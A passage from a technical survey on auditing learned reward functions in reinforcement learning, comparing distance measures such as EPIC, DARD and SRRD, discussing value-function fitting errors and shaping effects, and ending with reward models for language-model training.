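With random-action data, the distances barely changed. In Bouncing Balls, the regression model's distance went from 0.028 to 0.029, and the comparison model's went from 0.110 to 0.108. The researchers give three reasons for this. The environments were simple enough to model accurately, DARD predicts only one step at a time so errors don't build up, and small errors in the predicted state usually made little difference to the reward.

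Reacher with expert data was the exception. With the learned transition model, the regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the comparison model's from 0.251 to 0.210. An expert keeps the tip of the arm close to the target, so the reward depends mainly on whether the tip is just inside or just outside the goal area. The learned transition model tended to predict movements that were too large, because it was trained to minimise squared error, which hardly penalises mistakes on very small movements. Its predicted states therefore often lay clearly outside the goal area, where the reward was easier to predict and the reward models agreed more closely with the intended reward.

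This kind of error is dangerous because it makes a learned reward look better than it is. Wulfe and colleagues work through what a faulty transition model can do:

- If two rewards differ only by shaping on all moves, including impossible ones, the faulty model does no harm because the shaping cancels whatever next states it draws.
- If they are equivalent only on possible moves, a model that predicts impossible moves can raise a false alarm.
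- If they differ on some possible moves, a model that never predicts those moves can hide the difference.

Their example of a hidden difference is a driving simulator in which crashes are rare. A fitted model may never predict a crash, so two rewards that disagree only about crashes may look the same. The auditor can guard against this by including crashes in the coverage distribution. The canonical form starts from the reward for the transition itself, so it still reflects a disagreement about crashes.

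DARD did badly in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues fitted a regression model to the maze's intended reward. DARD's distance between the model and that reward was 0.195 with random movement and 0.480 with expert movement, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. The agent moves only a short way on each step, so the rewards are similar, which DARD handles badly. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

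The maze is also an easy case for EPIC. Its intended reward depends on the current state and action but not the next state, so models trained on it tend to ignore the next state. The impossible transitions that EPIC samples therefore have little effect on its results, so its good results in the maze are weak evidence that it would work well in environments like Bouncing Balls.

### Choosing which transitions to compare

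An auditor who solves the problem of impossible moves can still miss errors on possible ones, because no distance can detect a flaw in transitions that the coverage distribution leaves out. Gleave and colleagues measured how much the choice of coverage matters by computing each EPIC distance in the maze on three sets of transitions. One set came from random movement, another from an expert that heads for the goal, and the third from a mixture that switched between the two policies with a probability of 0.05 at each step. The table also gives the score of a new policy trained on each reward. The policy trained on the intended reward scored −5.2.

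| Reward | Random movement | Expert | Mixture | Score of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparison | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The choice of coverage hardly mattered for the four learned rewards. Each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the rewards ranked in the same order in all three columns.

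The two adversarial rewards were learned from demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to imitate an expert while training a model to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. The reward comes from that model. The policies trained alongside these rewards did well, but new policies trained on them failed. Gleave and colleagues had trained five versions of each reward and kept the best, so the failures were not just unlucky runs. These rewards had large EPIC distances even on the expert's own transitions, so an auditor would have rejected them with any of the three sets.

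The audit's result for Mirage, the reward with a flaw near one spot behind the wall, depended heavily on the choice of coverage. On random movement, Mirage's distance is half that of the regression model, the best of the learned rewards. On expert movement, it is almost zero. An auditor using either kind of movement alone would have approved Mirage, which produced one of the worst policies. A mixture of the two reveals the flaw because the expert actions often take the agent round the wall and the random actions then take it off the direct route.

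This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, which includes a factor K that grows when an optimal policy makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. If a policy settles at a spot that accounts for one transition in 100,000 of the data, K is around 100,000 and the bound allows almost any loss. For the same reason, an auditor who has the compute to train a policy on the learned reward should add that policy's transitions to the coverage distribution. Mirage draws a trained policy away from the goal, so those transitions are the most likely to expose it.

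A wide confidence interval might also have exposed the problem with Mirage. Gleave and colleagues estimated each distance from 30 random samples and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval. For the four learned rewards, the intervals stayed within 1 per cent of the average. For Mirage on random movement, the interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035 around an average of 0.017. A few rare transitions can produce an interval this wide, so it is worth checking for them before relying on the average. The interval would not have helped with the expert's data, where its upper end was only 0.00009.

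They also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions:

- One shuffled the states, actions and next states from random movement.
- One drew the components of each state from a bell curve, with no regard to the maze.
- One confined random movement to a tiny square that did not contain the goal.
- One followed a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The regression and comparison models ranked ahead of both adversarial rewards in all of these except the tiny square, where the regression model's distance rose to 0.705. Under the bell curve, the regression model's distance was 0.398, more than ten times its distance under any of the three sensible distributions. Mirage's distance never exceeded 0.05. Broad coverage is not enough if it falls on the wrong transitions, and Gleave and colleagues recommend covering the plausible transitions widely without putting weight on impossible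 ones.

The mixture of expert and random movement worked in a small maze where an expert was available. In a larger environment, a flaw could lie somewhere that neither comes near.

### Comparing rewards from a partial record

The methods so far assume that the auditor can evaluate both rewards on any transition. Sometimes the auditor has only logged transitions and the reward each one received, as with hospital records. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls this condition transition sparsity. It can arise because nobody collected enough data or because most combinations of states are impossible.

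EPIC's standard estimate is wrong when transitions are missing from the record, even if every recorded reward is correct. It cancels the potential Φ(s) by subtracting the average reward for leaving s. Suppose there are eight states, the potential at s is 20, and the record contains only three of the eight transitions out of s. The estimate adds the three rewards but still divides by eight, so it removes only 7.5 of the potential and leaves 12.5.

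The paper measures this effect in an example with eight states and one action, where every transition has a reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials of up to 20 in size. These rewards are all equivalent, so the canonical reward for a given transition should be the same for every potential. Over 1,000 random potentials, its standard deviation was 0 with a complete record, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing.

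The paper's alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ stands for the states that follow s′, and S₂ for the states that follow s, leaving out any that end the episode. S₃ stands for all the starting states in the record. S₄ stands for the states that follow those in S₃, S₅ for the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ for the states that follow those in S₂.

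Of the first three averages, those for s and s′ use only states that follow them, as in DARD, while the third uses the whole record, as in EPIC. But these choices no longer cancel shaping completely. If φᵢ is the average potential over Sᵢ, the remaining shaping term is γ²φ₁ − γφ₂ + γφ₃ − γ²φ₄.

The other four averages cancel the leftover potentials. The term γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) contributes −γ²φ₁ and a new potential, γ³φ₅. The term −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) contributes γ²φ₄ and −γ³φ₅, so the new potential also cancels. The two terms that end in S₆ cancel φ₂ and φ₃ in the same way.

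Six of the eight terms, counting the reward itself, use transitions that follow the dynamics, so the record is likely to contain them. The other two pair S₃ with S₆ and S₄ with S₅, and may include many transitions missing from the record. Some of their transitions will always be present, though, because the states in S₁ are also in S₄ and those in S₂ are also in S₃.

The paper supports this with a theorem that bounds the relative error from shaping that remains when transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The theorem assumes that the record has nearly all the transitions that follow the dynamics.

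The theorem is weaker evidence for SRRD over DARD than its bounds suggest. Its relative error is the leftover shaping divided by Z times the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD and EPIC. Before that division, the leftover shaping is at most 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD and 4M for EPIC. SRRD's advantage over DARD therefore comes entirely from dividing by twice as many terms. The paper divides this way because a canonical reward with more terms can be larger, but it isn't necessarily larger, so the case for SRRD over DARD rests on the experiments.

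#### The tests, from grids to patient records

The researchers first used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls of the same size. They made a random reward and a shaped copy of it, then recorded part of each by letting an agent move at random. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. Since the two rewards are equivalent, the correct distance between them is 0. They varied the number of recorded episodes from 1 to 2,000 and ran 200 trials for each setting.

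When the agent sometimes jumped to a random square, SRRD's distance approached 0 with less data than DARD's, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the record covered less than 10 per cent of all combinations, however long the record was. EPIC then did almost as badly as a comparison without canonicalisation, and SRRD did clearly best.

These tests used only equivalent rewards, so a distance that is always 0 would have passed them perfectly. The researchers also ran a classification test, which requires a distance to separate different rewards as well. They created agents with different behaviour and computed several rewards for each, either from a formula or by inverse reinforcement learning from the agent's trajectories. A program then guessed which agent each new reward came from by finding the most similar rewards whose agents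 were known.

The test covered seven domains: the two above, a drone battle, the strategy game StarCraft II, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. Each domain had four kinds of reward, which made 28 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses in two of the domains.

| Domain and reward | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
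|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| StarCraft II, adversarial | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| MIMIC-IV, formula with shaping | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, adversarial | 56.5 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 63.3 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 comparisons and averaged about 4 percentage points more than EPIC. Its lead was largest for rewards from formulas and game scores. The researchers suggest that learned rewards may also differ in ways other than potential shaping, and SRRD doesn't remove those differences.

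The classification test is quite different from an audit, because a distance can tell agents apart by their rewards without predicting regret. The experiments did not include training policies to check whether a small SRRD distance means low regret. The paper does prove that, as with EPIC, the difference in performance goes to zero as the distance does.

The researchers also used regression to predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones, and they report that SRRD still did better than EPIC and DARD. Regression makes the calculation complete, but it has to fill in transitions unlike those in the record, where its predictions are least reliable, so the problem of the impossible moves in Bouncing Balls returns.

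### Whether estimating values costs too much

Value-adjusted levelling does not use transitions that are impossible in the environment, but it requires a value function and an average over next states. Skalse and colleagues say an auditor can estimate both from samples of the environment.

Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training policies, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that estimating a value function can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. The paper therefore leaves value-based distances out of its experiments.

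The objection is fair for small environments. With 100 states and 5 actions, a standard method for finding the best policy repeatedly computes the value of all 500 state-action pairs and takes the highest value in each state. Evaluating a random policy also computes values for all 500 pairs, but averages them in each state, and it takes a similar number of repetitions.

In large environments, the objection is weaker. A policy in training keeps changing, so training usually requires new data, as well as enough exploration to find good behaviour. An auditor can instead collect data from one fixed policy and reuse it for every reward under comparison. That policy can be one that already runs safely, which matters in hospitals or on roads.

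EPIC still takes much less computation. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons between rewards for a simple task in which a point moves along a line. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and a more precise one just under two hours, while training policies on the rewards with three random seeds took about four hours. Value-based distances have no such quick version, and in large environments they also introduce error because the value function must be fitted.

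### Why one next state per transition is not enough

Samples from the environment can mislead even an auditor who has plenty of them and a perfect value function. Value-adjusted levelling averages over all the next states that could follow an action, but a record of an agent's behaviour usually contains only one.

Suppose a coin flip decides the next state, and the quantity being averaged is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The canonical reward is the average, 0. An auditor who sees one flip per transition estimates it as +1 or −1, which is right on average. But computing a norm squares each estimate, which gives 1 either way, so the mean square is 1 when it should be 0. Recording more transitions doesn't help, because each one still contributes 1.

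On average, the squared samples exceed the square of the true average by the variance of the samples, so the error is largest where the outcome depends most on chance.

Using one sampled outcome per transition instead of an average can reverse the result of an audit. In the earlier two-button example, averaging over the coin flip showed that the learned reward was the opposite of the intended one. With one flip per transition, the coin's ±100 stays in both rewards and the distance is 0.01, the same wrong result as EPIC.

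The auditor can remove the bias by drawing two independent next states for the same state and action and multiplying the two samples instead of squaring one. With the simple coin, the four equally likely products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. To correlate two rewards, the auditor takes one reward's sample from the first next state and the other's from the second. For the two buttons, this gives the correct correlation of −1.

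The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. With the buttons, each product is about 10,000 or −10,000, while the true answer is −1. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 would take about ten billion pairs of flips. Drawing many next states for each action and averaging the results before multiplying takes far fewer samples. A million flips per button gives each canonical reward a standard error of 0.1.

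Drawing several next states requires returning to exactly the same state. A simulator can usually do that, but a robot in a kitchen can't, and in continuous environments a record almost never contains the same state twice. When each action has only one possible outcome, a single sample is enough. Otherwise the auditor needs a transition model that reproduces the range of outcomes. A network trained to minimise squared error on a single predicted state learns the average outcome. If a robot passes a post on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise, the average path runs into the post. The learned transition models in Bouncing Balls and Reacher made single predictions, but chance played little part in those environments, so their good results don't show how well such models would work where chance plays a larger part.

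## How fitted models limit the audit

In an environment with millions of states, an auditor can't work out the value of each one, so a neural network has to estimate them. The audited reward and the policy later trained on it are usually networks too. All of these networks make errors, but the proofs about canonical forms and harmless shaping assume exact values and exact learning.

### Errors in the value function

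Value-adjusted levelling turns a reward into the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over next states S′, where V is the value function of a fixed policy. If a network returns V(s) + ε(s) instead of V(s), the canonical reward changes by the average of γε(S′) − ε(s). This is potential shaping with ε as the potential, so even a poor estimate of V leaves the reward's ranking of policies unchanged.

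Errors in the fitted value functions do affect the comparison between rewards, because each reward needs its own value function. If the errors differ, different shaping remains in each reward, and equivalent rewards no longer get the same canonical form. In the two-state example, the shaped reward has a value of 1 in X and −3 in Y under the random policy. Suppose the network estimates −2 for Y and gets everything else right.

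| Move | Intended reward, exact values | Shaped reward, exact values | Shaped reward, value of Y off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y to Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y to X | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The correlation between the intended and shaped rewards falls from 1 to 0.83, which raises their EPIC distance from 0 to 0.29. The harmful one-way bonus is only slightly further from the intended reward, at 0.35. An auditor who rejects rewards at distances of 0.25 or more would reject both.

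A large error that both value functions share has the opposite effect. The intended reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them should be 1, the maximum. If both value functions overestimate Y by 10, the canonical rewards become −0.5, 5.5, −4.5 and −10.5 for the intended reward and 0.5, 4.5, −5.5 and −9.5 for its negative. The shared error now accounts for most of the variation in both lists, so their correlation is 0.99 and their distance is 0.08. A reward that reverses the policy ordering would therefore pass the audit. Shared errors are plausible because an auditor will often fit both networks to the same transitions with the same settings, and both will tend to do worst in states that the data rarely cover.

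Small relative errors in the values can distort the canonical rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of about 1 per step add up to values of about 100, so a 1 per cent error in a value is as large as the reward itself. The harmful errors are those that change from one state to the next, since adding 1 to every value changes each canonical reward by only 0.01.

An auditor who can average the canonical rewards over many actions and next states from the same state can measure the fitting error directly. With exact values, these rewards are advantages, which average zero in each state over the fixed policy's actions. The average under fitted values therefore equals the leftover shaping.

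### A test with a known answer

Skalse and colleagues tried value-adjusted levelling with a fitted value function in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where 11 numbers describe the state and 2 describe the action. They used a policy that acts at random and estimated its value function with a four-layer network. The intended reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. They compared it with four others:

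- a copy with random potential shaping
- a reward that adds a second, less important target by also penalising distance to it, with a fifth of the weight
- a random linear function of the state, action and next state
- the negative of the intended reward

The distances range from 0 to 2. The table compares the estimated distances with those an exact calculation should give. The last column shows each estimate converted to a correlation.

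| Reward | Exact distance | Estimated distance | Correlation implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Second target | probably 0.2 or less | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The 0.2 figure is approximate. Canonicalisation is linear, so the second-target reward's canonical form is the intended reward's canonical form plus a term that should be about a fifth as large. The random reward's distance from the intended reward should be near 1.41, the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

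The estimates rank the four rewards correctly but have the wrong magnitudes. The value function is almost certainly the cause, since the researchers had exact formulas for the rewards and a simulator for the dynamics. Reacher is also deterministic, so using one next state per transition introduces no bias.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimated distances are wrong because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That would explain why the distance to the shaped copy was too large, but not why the distance to the negative was too small. A simpler explanation is that unrelated errors in two canonical forms weaken the correlation between them, whether positive or negative, and so pull every distance towards 1.41.

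They add that inflated distances are not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. That seems right for rewards as different as a shaped copy and a negative, but it is less clear for closer cases. The second-target reward should be almost harmless, yet its distance was only 0.12 smaller than the random reward's. They give no error bars, so a second fit might have reversed their order.

### Setting a threshold

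No fixed threshold would have worked in Reacher. A limit of 0.5 rejects the harmless copy, and a limit of 1 accepts it but rejects the second target, which does very little harm. An auditor can instead measure how large a distance the method gives when the true distance is zero. For example, they could make 20 copies of a reward with random potential shaping and run each through the whole procedure, including a fresh fit of the value function. A harmless learned reward would come out further away than all 20 copies by chance about 1 time in 21.

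A learned reward can still be harmful if its distance falls within the range of the harmless copies. If harmless copies have distances of up to 0.9, many harmful rewards will too. The auditor can test which flaws the audit detects by adding flaws with known effects on returns to the intended reward, such as one that makes the best policy lose 10 per cent of the range of returns. If the flawed rewards' distances are no larger than those of the harmless copies, the audit can't detect flaws of that size.

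The shaping in the copies should be about as large as the shaping the auditor expects in the learned reward. Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so the network has to fit the potential as well as the original values, which is harder when the potential is large or irregular.

Averaging the outputs of several networks also helps. If sixteen networks have independent errors, the error of their averaged output is about a quarter as large as one network's. Averaging does not reduce errors that all sixteen share, such as those in states missing from the data.

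### Rewards that barely change between steps

DARD did badly in the maze, where neighbouring moves have almost the same reward. Figures from Wulfe and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Without canonicalisation, the regression model's distance from the intended reward was 0.0066. If the model's errors are unrelated to the reward, their spread is about 1.3 per cent of the reward's spread across the maze. DARD's adjustment removed most of the reward's variation but left most of the error. Its distance was 0.195, which implies that the errors are about 41 per cent as large as the remaining variation.

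Suppose the earlier robot moves along a one-metre track in one-centimetre steps, and its intended reward is minus its distance to the goal in metres. A learned reward has an independent error of about 0.02 in each state. Across the whole track, the intended and learned rewards have a correlation of 0.998. DARD turns the intended reward into 0.01 for a step towards the goal and −0.01 for a step away. The errors are now larger than the signal, so the correlation falls to 0.58, which gives a DARD distance of 0.46.

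That distance overstates the harm. A robot that starts a metre away and walks to the goal collects about 50 more reward over 100 steps than one that stays put, while the errors on the 100 states it visits add up to only about 0.2. A policy trained on the learned reward might stop a few centimetres from the goal, at a spot where the error is favourable, but it would not stay at the far end.

The evidence from the maze is mixed. Wulfe and colleagues' policies scored −8.0 when trained on the regression model and −4.7 when trained on the intended reward (standard errors 0.95 and 0.48), so the reward model may have had a real fault. Gleave and colleagues found almost no gap in the same maze, and Wulfe and colleagues say they could not exactly reproduce those scores.

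Value-adjusted levelling is less sensitive to noise in the reward model because the value of the next state sums many future rewards, but it needs a more precise value function. A robot moving at random stays roughly where it is, so with a discount factor of 0.99, each centimetre closer to the goal raises the value by about 1. Values on the track range over about 100, so the network must resolve differences between neighbouring states of about 1 per cent of that range.

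Collecting more transitions does not help with either kind of error. Wulfe and colleagues drew 100 datasets at each of several sizes and measured how much the distances varied between them. For their regression model, DARD varied less than EPIC, which evaluates the model on moves unlike its training data. But this variation reflects only random sampling. With enough data, DARD's estimate in the maze would settle near 0.195, and a narrow confidence interval around that number would not show whether the distance came from noise.

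### Equivalent rewards can train different policies

Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, but it can change which policy a learner finds. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, illustrates why. It keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, it shifts the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

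In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, first published in 2003, Wiewiora (2011) compares two such learners. One receives shaped rewards, and the other receives the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Given the same experience, both change their tables by the same amounts at every step.

In the two-state example, suppose the shaped learner's table starts at zero everywhere, the unshaped learner's starts at 4 in state Y and zero in X, and each update moves an entry halfway to its target. When the agent first moves from X to Y, the shaped learner's target is its reward of 3, since its table holds only zeros. The unshaped learner's target is its reward of 1 plus half of its value of 4 in Y, which is also 3. Both entries rise from 0 to 1.5. When the agent then stays in Y, the shaped learner's entry falls from 0 to −0.5 and the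 unshaped learner's falls from 4 to 3.5. The two tables always differ by exactly the potential.

Most learners choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, and the potential adds the same amount to all of them, so the two learners choose each action with the same probability. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict", since the proof needs both learners to have the same sequence of samples. The condition is less strict for these learners, because equal probabilities at every step produce the same experience on average. The condition fails for learners that explore in other ways, and the same paper cites work showing that some forms of shaping provably speed up learners that build a model of the environment.

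Shaping amounts to an initial guess about values, and a bad guess can make learning very slow. Wiewiora notes that in goal-reaching tasks, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are below the true ones. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the choice of initial Q-values can prevent Q-learning from succeeding even when the potential is the optimal value function. Under that shaping, the best action in each state has a reward of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the reward alone identifies the best action. On a 25 by 25 grid, Q-learning succeeded quickly with initial Q-values of 0 or 0.01, but not within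 100,000 steps with initial values of 1 or −1. With initial values of −1, a poor action can have a higher Q-value than the untried ones as soon as the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps repeating it. With initial values of 1, an action's Q-value falls after each attempt, so the agent has to try all the actions many times.

#### Results with neural networks

Müller and Kudenko also tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. They shifted the potential of every state by a constant, except at the end of an episode, where the potential must be zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shift of −100 adds 1 to the reward on every ordinary step and 100 on the step that ends the episode. These additions have the same discounted total however long the episode lasts, so every shifted version ranks policies the same way.

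In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. The shaping rewarded keeping the pole upright. DQN learned faster than without shaping when the shift added nothing to the reward for ordinary steps or subtracted from it, but performance stayed close to zero when the shift added to it. This is probably because letting the pole fall then brings a large reward at once, while the larger total for keeping it up is spread over many later steps, and the network has to learn to predict it.

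In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches the top of a hill. Only the version without a shift and the version that added 1 per step solved the task reliably. Adding 1 worked best because it cancels the constant penalty, though the same harmless change ruined learning in the other task. Each result is an average over ten training runs, which varied little where learning succeeded, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

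Wiewiora's proof does not cover ordinary networks, because updating a network for one state also changes its estimates for other states, while updating a table changes only one entry. The equivalence would still hold if the learner trained on the original reward added a fixed Φ(s) to its network's output, because both networks would then receive identical updates. In practice, people compare two ordinary networks, one trained on the original reward, which has to fit the optimal Q-values, and one trained on the shaped reward, which has to fit those values minus the potential. A network that can represent one of these functions well may represent the other badly, so the two learners can end with different policies however long they train.

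Suppose that a very crude learner in the two-state example keeps only two numbers, one for going to X and one for going to Y, regardless of where it starts. It learns from a log in which an agent stayed where it was 90 per cent of the time. Under the intended reward, going to Y earns 1 and going to X earns 0, so the learner always goes to Y. Under the shaped reward, most of the log's moves to Y are stays, which earn −1, and the average over all moves to Y is −0.6. Most moves to X are also stays, which earn 0, and the average is −0.4. The learner now always goes to X, so its intended return starting from X is 0 instead of 2. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might benefit learners with a restricted view of the state but left the question open. This example shows that shaping can also hurt them.

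#### A limit on how much shaping can matter

Dai and Walter (2019) prove in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* that shaping has only a modest effect on some learners. They study agents that maximise average reward per step, where every reward lies between 0 and a known maximum. An agent travelling from one state to another forgoes some reward compared with earning the maximum on every step. The maximum expected hitting cost is the largest expected amount forgone between any two states, when the agent follows the policy that minimises this amount for each pair.

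For example, suppose an agent earns 0.89 per step in one state and 0.99 in another, out of a maximum of 1. An attempt to switch states succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so a switch takes 20 steps on average. Compared with earning the maximum, the agent loses 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 on average when leaving the first state and 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 when leaving the second. The hitting cost is the larger of these, 2.2. Shaping can reduce one loss only by increasing the other by the same amount, so the lowest hitting cost it can achieve is 1.2, when the two losses are equal.

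The same argument works in general. Shaping does not change the cost of a round trip, and the more costly direction always accounts for at least half of that cost. Shaping can therefore change the hitting cost by at most a factor of two in either direction. The theorem requires a finite hitting cost and an optimal average reward below the maximum.

Dai and Walter apply this to UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. Their bound on the reward it loses while learning is proportional to the hitting cost when that cost is at least 1, so shaping can change the bound by at most a factor of two. Their bound on the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the hitting cost, so shaping can change that bound by at most a factor of four.

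DQN's results differed by far more than this, but that does not contradict the theorem. The theorem applies to UCRL2, which explores systematically and uses tables, and it requires shaped rewards to stay inside the known range. Dai and Walter say that shaping may matter more with discounted returns or with learners that, like DQN, explore by occasionally acting at random. Together with the experiments, their result suggests that when equivalent rewards lead to very different policies, the cause is usually the learner's exploration or its network.

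To find out why a trained policy performs badly, an auditor can train new policies on two or three harmlessly shaped versions of the same reward. Any consistent difference between the new policies must come from training, since the versions rank policies identically. If all the new policies fail in the same way, the reward is more likely to be at fault. The test can also be useful after a successful run. In Bouncing Balls, the shaped copy trained better policies than the intended reward.

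### Estimating returns from logged data

An auditor may need to estimate the return of a policy that nobody can safely run, such as a new rule for treating hospital patients, using only a log of what a different policy did. One approach gives more weight to episodes in which the logging policy acted as the new one would. Wulfe and colleagues note that these estimates are unbiased only if the auditor knows the logging policy, and that they can vary widely. If the logging policy picks the new policy's action half the time, only about one 20-step episode in a million follows the new policy throughout.

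A fitted value function can combine parts of different episodes, but it can still fail under favourable assumptions. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's true value is a linear function of known features, which are numbers that describe each state and action, and that the log covers all the features well. It proves that, even then, the number of samples any method needs to estimate a given policy's value with useful accuracy can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

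A simplified example shows where the growth comes from. Suppose there are four features and the log contains four basic situations at every step, each with one feature equal to 1 and the others 0. Each basic situation leads to a mixed situation at the next step, where all four features equal 0.5. If every basic situation at some step is worth v, then by linearity the mixed situation at that step is worth 4 × 0.5 × v = 2v. Without discounting, every basic situation one step earlier is then also worth 2v, so values double with each step back from the end.

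After 20 doublings, a value of 1 at the start corresponds to an average reward of about one millionth at the end. To tell whether the policy is worth 1 or 0, the auditor has to distinguish that average from zero. If individual rewards vary by about 1, this takes about a trillion samples, and each extra step quadruples that number. The estimate has to extrapolate at every step because the log has no data on what happens after a mixed situation, even though the features are perfect and the log covers all of them equally.

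Complete episodes would fill that gap, because an episode that reaches a mixed situation also shows what follows. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that complete episodes remove the exponential growth when a learner is looking for a good policy, if two further conditions hold. The values of all policies must be linear in the features, and no policy can reach any situation much more often than the log contains it, a condition called concentrability. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows the same for estimating the value of a given policy.

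These conditions are hard to relax. The 2024 paper describes an earlier result by Foster and others in which the log has complete episodes and satisfies concentrability, but only the value of the policy under evaluation is linear. The number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the length of the task. Collecting new data does not fully solve the problem either. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves an exponential lower bound for learners that can interact with the environment, when only the optimal values are linear.

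An auditor can easily check whether a log contains complete episodes. Concentrability is much harder to establish, and a careful expert's log will usually fail it because the expert avoids states that other policies would visit. Nobody can confirm from the log alone that every policy's value function is linear in a given set of features, and a neural network's features satisfy this condition only approximately, if at all.

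These lower bounds are a smaller problem for comparing rewards than for evaluating a new policy. Value-adjusted levelling works with any fixed policy, so the auditor can use the policy that produced the log and estimate its values from the returns that followed each state. The estimates will still be poor in states that this policy rarely visits, and the canonical form requires those values for any action that leads to such states.

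#### When the data cannot reveal the error

The check proposed earlier was whether the canonical rewards in each state average zero over the fixed policy's actions. That average is the Bellman error of the value function, the gap between a state's estimated value and the average of the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Sutton and Barto show in their textbook that even unlimited data cannot always determine this error.

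Suppose a sensor always gives the same reading, and the reward at each step is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The environment could have a single state with a random reward. It could also have two hidden states, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 2, with a coin flip choosing the state at each step. Both environments produce the same distribution of readings and rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the best value estimate for the only reading is 2 in both environments. In the first, this estimate is exactly right and the Bellman error is zero. In the second, the two hidden states have true values of 1 and 3, and the Bellman errors are −1 and 1. These errors average to zero across the hidden states, so the check would indicate a perfect fit.

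The problem arises because two different states can produce the same reading. If the log records the full state, enough data determine the Bellman error, although the auditor still needs several sampled next states for each state and action to avoid the bias from single samples. A simulator can usually supply both the full state and the repeated samples. A log from cameras or medical tests often can't, and a value function that passes the check on such data may still distort the comparison between rewards.

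## Testing the reward models that train language models

The reward models that train chatbots are neural networks with their own fitting errors, but they are simpler to audit in one respect because the episode ends once the reward model scores the chatbot's response to a prompt, so the auditor has no later states to value. Developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a model of human preferences.

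### Scores are comparable only within a prompt

The human comparisons that train a reward model pair two responses to the same prompt. Developers usually assume that a person prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73 per cent, and so do scores of 103 and 102. However many people make them, comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, and cannot reveal an offset added to all of that prompt's scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential shaping in a one-step task adds such an offset, which depends only on the prompt.

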